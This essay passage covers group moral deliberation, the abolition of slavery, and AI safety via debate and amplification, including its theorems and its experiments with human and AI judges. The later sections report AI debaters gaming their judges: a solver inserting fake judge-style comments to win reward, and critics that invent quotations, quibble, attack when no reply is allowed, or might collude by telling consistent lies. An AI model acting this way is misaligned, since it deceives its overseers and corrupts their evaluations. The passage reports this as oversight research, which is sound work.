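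Groups that reached agreement often included people with extreme but unconfident opinions and someone who was confident in a moderate one. These "confident grays" had the most influence on the group's rating. They may have understood both sides best, or they may just have been in a good position to propose a compromise. The study can't distinguish these explanations because nobody knows the correct rating. A confident moderate would have helped the group agree just as much if one of the extreme opinions had been right.

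Groups also seem to favor different answers than individuals do. In *Many Heads Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2022), Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami gave people dilemmas in which someone breaks a moral rule to benefit the greatest number. Participants judged each dilemma alone, then in groups of four or five, then alone again. The groups were more willing to accept breaking the rule than their members were, on average, when judging alone before or after the discussion.

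When people answered alone again after the discussion, they moved partly away from the group's view. This suggests that the group setting itself affected the verdict, since people should have kept the group's view if discussion had given them a lasting insight. Conformity could make members go along with a view they didn't fully share, but it doesn't explain why groups shifted towards the utilitarian answer in particular. Keshmirian and colleagues think that groups make it less stressful to approve of breaking a moral rule. In their second experiment, held online, participants' anxiety fell during and after the discussion.

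Reduced anxiety doesn't show whether the groups judged better or worse. Fear can stop people from thinking clearly about a necessary sacrifice, but reluctance to harm someone may also be a response to a real moral reason. A doctor who would feel guilty about deceiving a patient might feel less guilty after a committee approved it, even if the committee found no new justification. Ng and colleagues found that thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms, which is roughly the opposite of the shift in groups. The experiments differ in their dilemmas and measures, but they give little support to the idea that all kinds of further deliberation shift moral verdicts in the same direction.

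### Did argument end slavery?

Laboratory arguments last minutes, so they may not show what argument can do over decades. The British campaign against the slave trade is probably the best historical case for optimism. In 1785 Thomas Clarkson, a student at Cambridge, entered a Latin essay competition on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. He began the essay hoping to win a prize, but what he learned while writing horrified him. On the road to London afterwards, he decided that if the essay was true, somebody should end the trade. Two years later he helped found a society to do that.

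The campaigners argued from principles that many of their opponents already accepted, such as the Golden Rule. They also supplied facts. Clarkson interviewed sailors and collected shackles, the society printed a diagram of captives packed into a slave ship, and Olaudah Equiano published an account of his own enslavement. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions against the trade, with roughly 390,000 signatures, mostly from people who had nothing obvious to gain.

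The strongest rival explanation was once economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery as the Caribbean plantations became less valuable. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still thriving when Parliament abolished the trade in 1807. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that suppressing the trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years, and that about 5,000 Britons died in the effort. Such a policy is hard to explain without some appeal to moral conviction.

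But conviction didn't have to come from good argument. Kaufmann and Pape give much of the credit to religious Dissenters who wanted to cleanse their own society of sin and whose votes both main parties needed. The central argument was also much older than the campaign. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, appealed to the golden rule in a protest against slavery, with little immediate effect. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *The Honor Code* (2010), stresses that people usually knew the arguments against a practice such as slavery long before they gave it up. He thinks a changing sense of honor helped lead the British to give up slavery, as workers came to see it as an insult to the dignity of labor.

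Enslaved people also fought for their freedom, most successfully in the revolution that began in Haiti in 1791. A large uprising in Jamaica at the end of 1831 helped convince British politicians that maintaining slavery would be dangerous. Electoral reform in 1832 weakened the planters' allies in Parliament. When Parliament voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire, it promised £20 million to the slaveholders and nothing to the people they had enslaved. In the United States, slavery ended only after a civil war.

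So argument probably mattered in Britain, but mainly by persuading people who didn't own slaves. Defeating those who did also took votes, revolts and compensation. That gives some support to Smith's hope that past moral agreement shows argument leading people to the truth, but less than he needed. Argument has helped bad causes too. In the early twentieth century, many educated reformers used the science of their day to argue for sterilizing people they considered unfit. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld a compulsory sterilization law by eight votes to one.

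## How are AI debate and amplification meant to make honest argument win?

In the studies of moral argument, people often changed their minds for reasons that had little to do with how good the arguments were. The rules of AI debate are meant to favor the honest side, and amplification is meant to get honest answers without an opponent. Since 2018, computer scientists have proved several theorems about debate that are relevant to the honesty claim, that an honest party beats a dishonest one. Most of these theorems assume that the judge answers small questions correctly.

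### The rules of the game

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, the two AI systems commit to their answers before arguing in front of the judge. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss, and neither benefits from helping the other mislead the judge.

The debaters choose their own answers. In the prognosis case, both systems could answer that the doctor should tell the patient, and then compete to defend that answer best. Irving and colleagues did not want to reward a system for fooling the judge, since that would train it to deceive. A debater may also answer that the question is too hard to settle, but it has to defend this like any other answer, because otherwise it could safely give that reply to every question.

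Debates can be short because a debater loses if it switches to a new answer or if its opponent refutes one of its points, even if its other points sound more convincing. Irving and colleagues imagine two systems debating where to go on vacation. The first answers Alaska and the second Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the first system now said "Hawaii", it would lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. The game is meant for systems that already know the best arguments, unlike two friends planning a trip, who would welcome the new suggestion.

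The debaters therefore follow a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. If both are skilled, that path is evidence about the whole tree, because each would have taken a better path if one were available. Similarly, an amateur who cannot evaluate a professional Go player's moves can still learn something about which of two professionals is better by watching them play one game and counting the score.

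### Ten halvings

The proposal's premise is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully. An example shows why this might be true. Suppose the doctor's prognosis rests on the hospital's records of 1,024 earlier patients with the same illness. One system, the proposer, claims that 520 of them died within six months. The other system, the challenger, has also gone through the records and counted 500, which is the true number. The judge has time to read only one record.

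1. The proposer states how many of the 520 deaths were in the first 512 records and how many in the last 512. The two numbers must add up to 520.
2. The challenger names a half in which the number is too high. There must be one, since otherwise the total would not be too high either.
3. The proposer divides its number for that half between two blocks of 256 records, and the challenger again names a block.
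4. After ten such choices, only one record is left. The proposer is now committed to the claim that this patient died within six months. The judge opens the record and finds a clinic visit in the ninth month.

If the proposer had said 500 and given true numbers all the way down, the challenger would have lost whichever blocks it named. So a proposer that expects a competent challenger does best to tell the truth at the start. The judge only has to check ten sums and read one record. Doubling the number of records would add one round, and a trillion records would need about 40 rounds. Irving and colleagues use the same method to settle how many prime numbers are below a very large number.

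The method also works on a chain of reasoning. If a conclusion rests on 1,024 steps, the proposer states what it had established by step 512, and the challenger says whether the mistake comes before or after that point. As before, halving the chain ten times leaves one step for the judge to check.

### Short lies and long refutations

A common objection is that falsehoods are often simple while their refutations are long, and in ordinary public argument the simpler story often wins. Anyone can say in a few seconds that patients who learn they are dying give up and die sooner. An honest opponent might have to explain that doctors tend to tell the sickest patients, who would have died sooner anyway, and then explain how a good study allows for this. A longer explanation also gives a dishonest debater more steps to attack.

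Debate is meant to help honest argument win by focusing on one disputed step. The honest debater outlines its explanation, and the dishonest debater has to say which step is false. If all the steps are true, whichever one the dishonest debater picks leads to a small question on which the honest debater is right. The honest debater can also demand that its opponent break down its own false claim, which will have a false part somewhere.

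This answers the worry about length well, but it assumes that judges will decide by the last disputed step rather than by which story sounded better at first. Irving and colleagues themselves worried that people may believe whatever they want to hear, and experiments are needed to measure how often real judges do this.

Some arguments rest on many weak pieces of evidence rather than a chain of steps. A case for telling the patient might combine ten such pieces, none of which matters much alone. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters should then state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the debater has overstated that confidence. They note that people find such arguments hard to judge.

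### Amplification

Amplification uses the same tree but starts at the bottom. Suppose an AI model can read one patient's record as well as a person can. To count the deaths in two records, a person gives one record to each of two copies of the model and adds their answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this combination of a human and a model M Amp(M). Developers then train the model to imitate Amp(M), so that it can count the deaths in two records without help. A person with two copies of the new model can count the deaths in four records, and the developers train the model to imitate that. After ten cycles, the model can count the deaths in all 1,024 records, and in each cycle the person only has to add two numbers.

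Developers can also train models to split questions and combine answers as people do, so a person doesn't need to take part every time. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* reports that models trained this way learned complex behavior, but the tests used algorithmic problems, not questions about medicine or morality.

Both debate and amplification depend on a hard question having parts small enough for a person to judge without understanding the whole. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) links them to "factored cognition", in which a person solves a difficult task by dividing it into manageable ones. In amplification, the person, or a model trained to imitate people, must know which subquestions to ask, whereas in debate the AI systems search for the decisive part and the person only has to judge it.

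Suppose there are 1,024 possible vacation destinations and a person can compare only two at a time. Amplification would work roughly like a ten-round knockout tournament. In a debate, one system names a destination, and the other wins if it can name a better one. Debate therefore has an advantage when finding the revealing question is too hard for people. Irving and colleagues think amplification could gain the same advantage if the model that asks the subquestions were trained to expose inconsistencies in the answers.

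In return, debate relies more than amplification on the contest between debaters. It assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, whereas ordinary amplification assumes that lying is harder than it is for a human to question the lie. Some parts of a question may also be hard to break down under either method. If the prognosis case comes down to the patient's control versus peace of mind, a person still has to weigh the two.

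### How hard a problem could a debate settle?

Irving and colleagues answered this with an analogy from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. They replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, n, such as n² or n³. If n is 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

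A judge program working alone can solve the problems in the class called P. If an AI system may propose a solution for the program to check, the two can solve those in NP. Sudoku puzzles are of this kind, since a completed grid is easy to check even when it is hard to find. If a second system may object to the solution, and the first may answer the objection, and so on, the program can judge claims of the form

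there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ such that ... H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, ...) is true

where q is the question, H is the judge program, and the debaters take turns choosing the x's. If the claim is true, the debater defending it has a good reply to everything its opponent can say. If it is false, the opponent does.

When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, claims of this form cover every problem in PSPACE. These are the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For any such problem, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal debate, in which each side plays as well as possible, gives the right answer. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. The judge could not work this out alone, but could watch two perfect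 players and count the score.

Amplification corresponds to a second definition of the same complexity class, in which a procedure solves a problem by calling itself, up to polynomial depth, on smaller parts of the problem. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better.

In "AI Safety via Debate", Irving, Christiano and Amodei call these results analogies because the debaters in the theorem have unlimited computing power and the judge program never makes a mistake. They do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE, but the theorem gives them hope that a weak judge need not hold back a strong system.

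A judge can also reach the verdict while reading very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits, or single yes-or-no symbols, that a judge has to read. Suppose a computation consists of 1,024 simple logical operations. One debater writes down the result of every operation, and the other points to one it says is wrong. The judge reads the position of that operation, which takes 10 bits, and then its two inputs and its result, for a total of 13 bits. For a computation with about a million operations, the judge would read 23 bits.

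Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for every problem efficient debate can decide, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of n, the length of the question in bits. This can't be improved much, because the judge must read at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on every bit of the question. The result limits only the judge's work, and the debaters are again assumed to be all-powerful. It also assumes that a judge can decide a point without its context. Irving and colleagues had considered a similar case, a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. Three is enough in theory, but they suspected that human judges would make more mistakes this way.

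### Debaters with limited computing power

A real AI system cannot search every possible argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore limits the honest debater to little more computation than solving the problem would take. The judge must use far less than that, while the dishonest debater may still use unlimited computing power.

The mathematics also includes human judgment, in the form of an oracle. In computer science, an oracle is a source that answers questions without revealing how. The debaters and the judge consult the human oracle on small questions. A procedure, such as a written plan, specifies which questions to ask and what to do with the answers. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn might plan to search for studies, exclude any with clear flaws, keep only randomized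 trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine their results statistically. The human oracle would answer whether a study has a clear flaw.

In the simplest version, the proposer carries out the procedure and writes down every step, and the challenger points to a step it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, which may mean asking a person one question. If the procedure has T steps, each honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the procedure is.

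This version allows cross-examination, a rule that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed in earlier work at OpenAI (*Writeup*). It lets one debater question a separate copy of the other that has not seen the rest of the debate. Suppose a dishonest debater says that the patient "declined information". When its opponent challenges one step, it says this means the patient changed the subject, and at another step it says the patient refused an offer to explain. A separate copy has to define the phrase without seeing which definition would be convenient.

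People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the more realistic version uses probabilities. The proposer might say that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If the challenger disputes this, the judge asks many people and compares the result with 75%. When the procedure needs a random number, each debater supplies part of it, so neither can choose a convenient one.

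Small lies could still add up, even if no single one is noticeable. Suppose a procedure has 1,024 steps and outputs yes if any step comes out as yes, and that with honest probabilities none ever would. If the proposer raises each step's probability of yes by a tenth of a percentage point, the chance of a final yes rises from zero to about 64% (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴). The theorem therefore requires the computation to be stable. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most ε, the probability of the final result must change by less than K × ε, for some constant K. With K = 2, shifts of a tenth of a percentage point would change the final probability by less than a fifth of a point.

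The number of human judgments then grows with K², so the method saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. Even a constant number of judgments can be large. In the published protocol, when K is 1, settling one challenge takes 192 × 150² × ln 100 human answers, or about 20 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted to prove that the number does not grow with the length of the procedure, not to make the protocol practical.

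In this version, the judge accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time if its defender is honest, and a false one at most 40% of the time if its challenger is honest. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable, much as adding independent voters does in Condorcet's theorem.

The theorem proves that, when these conditions hold and the honest debater plays well, the verdict matches what the specified procedure would output if someone carried it out in full with the human oracle's answers. The match is certain in the simple version and highly probable in the other. In the caffeine example, the verdict is whatever the planned review would conclude, which may be wrong about whether caffeine helps students learn. If the plan excludes good studies, or if people consistently miss a certain kind of flaw, an honest debate will reproduce those mistakes. The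 same would be true of a plan for settling a moral question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the case of an oracle that answers some questions wrongly to future work.

There must also be a complete argument that people could check step by step given enough time, and the proposer must be able to write it all down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that writing it down can be impossible even when an AI system's own reasoning is short, because the version people can check is much longer. Debaters would then have to expand only the parts they dispute, as in the halving example, which creates another problem.

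### A flaw that nobody can find

In the halving example, the challenger always knew which half was wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debates with human judges and debaters and found that challengers often didn't know where the error was. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

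For example, a dishonest proposer might claim that a number with many hundreds of digits is prime when it is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and there is no publicly known way to find them in a reasonable time. The proposer divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into four ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these four statements is false, and both debaters know that one must be, but neither knows which.

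The challenger can only guess which range contains a factor, and if it picks one without a factor, the proposer is right about that range and wins. Five rounds of dividing by four give 1,024 ranges, so a guessing challenger has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false statement. Lying is much easier here than refuting the lie, which is the opposite of what debate relies on.

One might let the challenger win by showing that there must be a mistake somewhere. That would work for prime numbers, because the quick test proves that a mistake exists. But most disputes have no such test, and a dishonest challenger could claim that a long, sound argument must contain a mistake. Amplification has the same weakness. If a person asks four assistants to search one range each, and each truthfully reports that it found no factor, the person may conclude that the number is prime. Barnes and Christiano had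 no solution, and thought the problem might seriously limit both methods.

### Estimating where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the challenger no longer has to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover must then pick a subclaim, say whether the estimate is too high or too low, and defend that answer in the next round. The prover gains more the further off the estimate was, and loses if it chose the wrong direction. Human judgment decides the last round.

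In the prime number example, the estimator gives each of the four ranges a 3/4 chance of containing no factor, and states that exactly one of them contains a factor. If the prover picks a range and divides it into four again, the estimator gives each smaller range a 15/16 chance of containing no factor. After five rounds, the estimate is 1,023/1,024, which is almost exactly right for nearly every range. The prover could gain much only by knowing where the factor is, so the dishonest argument fails when neither debater can find the flaw.

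An honest prover can win if it can answer every subclaim it relies on and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. Then ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that flaws overturn the majority is at most 20%, even if the same problem affects many studies at once. An argument in which 100 steps must all be correct has a ρ of 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

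An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover even when the argument is unstable. Instability therefore makes the method less useful but not less safe, because it leads the method to reject some true claims whose only available arguments are unstable. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable in this sense. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that developers could check proofs with software and use debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

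The first published proof contained an error in how it defined stability. Three computer scientists found and corrected it, and are now coauthors of the paper. The corrected result still has important limits. The estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so the prover can divide its argument into only a few parts at a time. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. The estimator's winning strategy may depend on how the prover plays, which makes training harder.

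### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes several of these limits. In its protocol, the challenger can win immediately by showing that the proposer's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random to debate further, using probabilities it can calculate from the argument's structure.

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies are correct and support it, and the proposer says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of the 66 are false examples. A challenger who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17/66 chance, about one in four, of catching a lie. If the proposer had said that only 50 do, there might be just one false example, and a random choice could easily miss it. Under this protocol, the proposer would lose for relying on such a narrow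 majority.

If each study in turn depends on 99 pieces of evidence, and each of those on 99 more, the chance of catching a liar in a single debate may be as low as 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. About 300 debates would still catch the liar with more than 99% probability, whereas checking everything would mean examining 970,299 pieces of evidence.

The challenger doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, so hiding the flaw no longer helps. The guarantee holds for each question separately. Each side does best by following the rules honestly, whatever the other does. The honest proposer must still be able to answer all its own subclaims and find an argument that isn't fragile.

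Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, asking people questions without examining how they reach their answers. If an argument has d levels and the best way of breaking it down has sensitivity ρ at each level, the number of human judgments any such protocol needs grows like ρᵈ. Knowing more about human judgment might allow a better protocol. Li and colleagues describe work by Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) that does not need a second debater, either when the computation tolerates a small share of wrong answers from the oracle (here, human judgment) or when the oracle has a certain algebraic structure, which human judgment seems unlikely to have.

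### Can AI systems learn to debate honestly?

The theorems show that an honest debater has a good strategy, but they don't show that training will find it. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both systems learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one starts lying again and wins.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats debate as a learning problem. Lechner and colleagues think AI systems' main advantage over people is more likely to be facts that the systems have learned and people have not than the greater computing power that the earlier theorems assume. In their model, the debaters do not know exactly how the judge decides. In each round, the proposer answers a new question, the two sides debate, and the judge gives a verdict, but the debaters never see the true answer. Lechner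 and colleagues count how often the proposer is wrong.

In some cases, debaters that oppose each other can never learn the right answers, while debaters that cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperative debaters can choose the arguments on which the judge's verdicts reveal the most about the judge, but a debater whose only goal is to win has no reason to do this.

This result does not show that developers should stop making debaters compete, because the model assumes that cooperative debaters both want to answer correctly. People want to oversee AI systems because they cannot assume this. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but warned that the systems could then collude by telling consistent lies.

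Lechner and colleagues also studied what happens when the judge sometimes gives the wrong verdict. In ordinary learning of this kind, where the learner is told the answer after each question, a good learner's error rate eventually falls to about 1% if 1% of those answers are wrong. Learning from debate can be much more sensitive to wrong verdicts. They constructed problems that a learner with a perfect judge could master after d mistakes, but on which k wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. When d is large, a judge who is wrong 1% of the time could leave the proposer wrong many times as often, however long the training lasts.

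## Does honest argument win in experiments with AI debaters?

The theorems about debate assume that judges get small questions right and that honest debaters play well. Only experiments can show how closely real judges and AI systems meet these assumptions. Researchers usually choose questions with known answers, have AI systems argue for a right answer and a wrong one, and count how often the judge picks the right one.

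The first successes came from debates about a text that the judge could not see. In the set-up described in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters know a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, while the judge sees only their arguments and certified quotations from it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this early work. Very short debates did not help judges, but in 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then reported the first gains in judge accuracy from training models to debate.

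Some of this benefit probably came from quotations that the judge would not otherwise have seen. Zachary Kenton and colleagues therefore tested debate in 2024 on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where judges could see the whole problem but were worse than the debaters at solving it. Judges who saw a debate were not consistently more accurate than judges who answered alone. Debate could even make judges less accurate if they were much weaker than the debaters or were the same model as the debaters.

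### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19 as the topic because they wanted judges with strong views, which people seldom have about a story they have never read. They collected 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles and recruited 68 judges in the United States, half with mainstream beliefs about the disease and half skeptical of those beliefs.

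Each judge first said whether they thought a claim was true. In the debates, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In the consultancy sessions, a single copy argued for an answer chosen at random. Each format had 448 sessions. The table shows how often judges were right.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
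|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points for both mainstream and skeptical judges. Rahman and colleagues emphasize that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges, at 15.2 points, but about half of that advantage arose because consultancy made these judges less accurate. For skeptical judges, the advantage was 4.7 points, which could have been due to chance.

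A lone consultant could be persuasive on either side. Judges who started out wrong switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth, and judges who started out right switched 51% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. The consultant was therefore somewhat more persuasive when arguing for the truth, even with no opponent to rebut its false arguments, but it misled judges too often for a single adviser to be safe.

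Debate mainly helped human judges keep correct answers. Among judges who were right at first but not very confident, 12% changed to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 41% after consultancy. Judges who were wrong at first corrected themselves about equally often under both methods.

Debate also made people's confidence a better guide to whether their verdicts were right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and someone who said "50%" every time would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy, where they heard only one adviser, so their confidence after consultancy was a worse guide than always saying "50%".

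Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges on the COVID-19 claims and on claims about climate change. On COVID-19, an ordinary GPT-4o judge was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about as often as the human judges. When the researchers gave the judge a human participant's age, politics and beliefs, and shared these details with the debaters, its accuracy rose to 78.5%. But AI judges may already know many of the answers from their training, so a high score doesn't show how much they learned from the debate.

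### People judging unfamiliar science

In the COVID-19 debates, the AI systems still had sources that the judges lacked. Carro and colleagues gave the debaters no special source and relied on the debaters having greater general ability than the judges. The debaters were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and each spoke three times, for at most 100 words. Across five versions of the experiment, 507 people took part.

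The questions came from ten scientific topics that most people know little about. In a debate on supersonic aircraft, for example, one side said the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which is true. The other side said the government had funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. About half the judges began with a false general belief, such as the idea that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

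| What judges saw or did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, followed by a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A debate, followed by a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, followed by a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from a single debate and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant. The third row shows whether what judges learned carried over to another question on the same topic, such as whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight. Judges did about as well on these questions as on the ones they had seen debated, but the gain was not statistically significant.

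The judges chose between two answers, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. More than half of the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% therefore only brought them up to chance. But judges in all the other debate conditions also finished above 50%, which makes it less likely that the 57.6% was due to luck.

Voting worked best. Carro and colleagues tested it by reanalyzing existing answers, combining those that people had given separately after reading a debate. Giving more weight to confident people's votes made sense because confidence helped predict accuracy. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, although only about a quarter of judgments were that confident.

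Discussion between the human judges did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% after they read the debate and 62.2% after they talked it over. In the puzzle experiments, a group member who was right could often show the others why, but a judge here who correctly believed that the United States had banned supersonic flights had no comparable way to prove it, since everyone had read the same debate.

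### AI judges and their panels

AI judges gained much less from the same debates. The larger models answered about 85% to 93% of the questions correctly without help, probably because the facts were in their training data. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% and made no significant difference to the other large models. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

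Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief slightly less accurate, but it helped a Gemini model with the same false beliefs. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions asked judges both to answer from their assigned perspective and to change their minds if they heard strong reasons. A judge that kept a false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

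In another experiment, panels of three or seven of these AI judges read a debate and then discussed it. Some panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and others mixed models from different companies. Carro and colleagues counted how often judges in the minority changed their answers.

| Panel | Minority judges who gave up the right answer | Minority judges who gave up the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
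| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical models, judges who were right gave in more often than judges who were wrong, even though they had been slightly more confident on average. In panels of different models, judges who were wrong gave in more often, and discussion raised the accuracy of the seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. For panels of three, this reversal could have been due to chance. The mixed panels also gave each judge a different demographic profile, so it is unclear whether the variety of models or of profiles helped.

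Requiring panels of three identical AI models to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. This finding may not apply to people.

### What happens when debaters train against a judge?

The debaters in the two human experiments were ordinary models following instructions. Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems, and training is a harder test. A system that practices against the same judge many thousands of times may learn to win by exploiting the judge's systematic errors, which is called judge hacking.

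In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), one AI model rates another's work and training reinforces whatever gets high ratings. The judge was a smaller model that did not change during training. In the debate version, a critic argued against each solution before the judge voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. If six votes went to the solver, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. A single model played both solver and critic and learned from both roles.

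Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as the judge approved more of its answers. The solver had begun to insert comments that read as if the judge or a critic had written them, and almost a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level, and the judge remained reliable for much longer. A solver trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

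The improvement of two percentage points is modest, but Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy did not collapse. On tasks without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

Slower learning may explain some of this stability. The debate version used a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only half of its training went into writing solutions. These differences could delay judge hacking, but they would not obviously raise the peak.

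Kenton and colleagues also had to limit the length of the critic's critiques. In early experiments the critiques grew longer and longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they can keep a critic from fully explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues believe that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

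The critic remained dishonest even with a word limit. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on defeating them, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It often quibbled over the wording of a problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and used capital letters for emphasis. Letting the solver reply made this weakened judge more reliable, although the solver used similar tricks.

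In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues tested whether knowing the truth is enough to convince a weaker judge of it. They first trained the critic to say whether solutions were correct, and it learned to do this fairly well. When they then rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too erratic to learn from.

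### Critics that broke the judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran a similar experiment with smaller models, and their solvers also became more accurate. With a weak judge, debate did better than training without a critic, but not as well as training on the true answers.

However, the judge became much less reliable, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In longer debates, it even agreed with the solver at first, then attacked in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply. A stronger judge stayed reliable for longer but showed the same trend.

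The solver may have kept improving while the judge got worse because correct solutions still won more often than incorrect ones. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. A solver is then four times as likely to win if it is right, even though the verdicts are nearly useless for telling whether a particular solution is right. Debate might therefore train a good adviser even when nobody should trust the verdict of an individual debate. That would do little to help the hospital in the prognosis case, where the doctor acts on the verdict.

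Wells and colleagues mostly blame the rules, which always reward the critic for getting a solution rejected and let it speak last. They suggest penalizing critics for spurious objections or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. But the critic had the same two advantages in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, and the judge stayed fairly reliable. The difference may be due to word limits, or to the larger models and harder problems. Wells and colleagues also caution that their graphs come from one random seed, and that they had spent more effort improving the instructions for debate than for the version without a critic.

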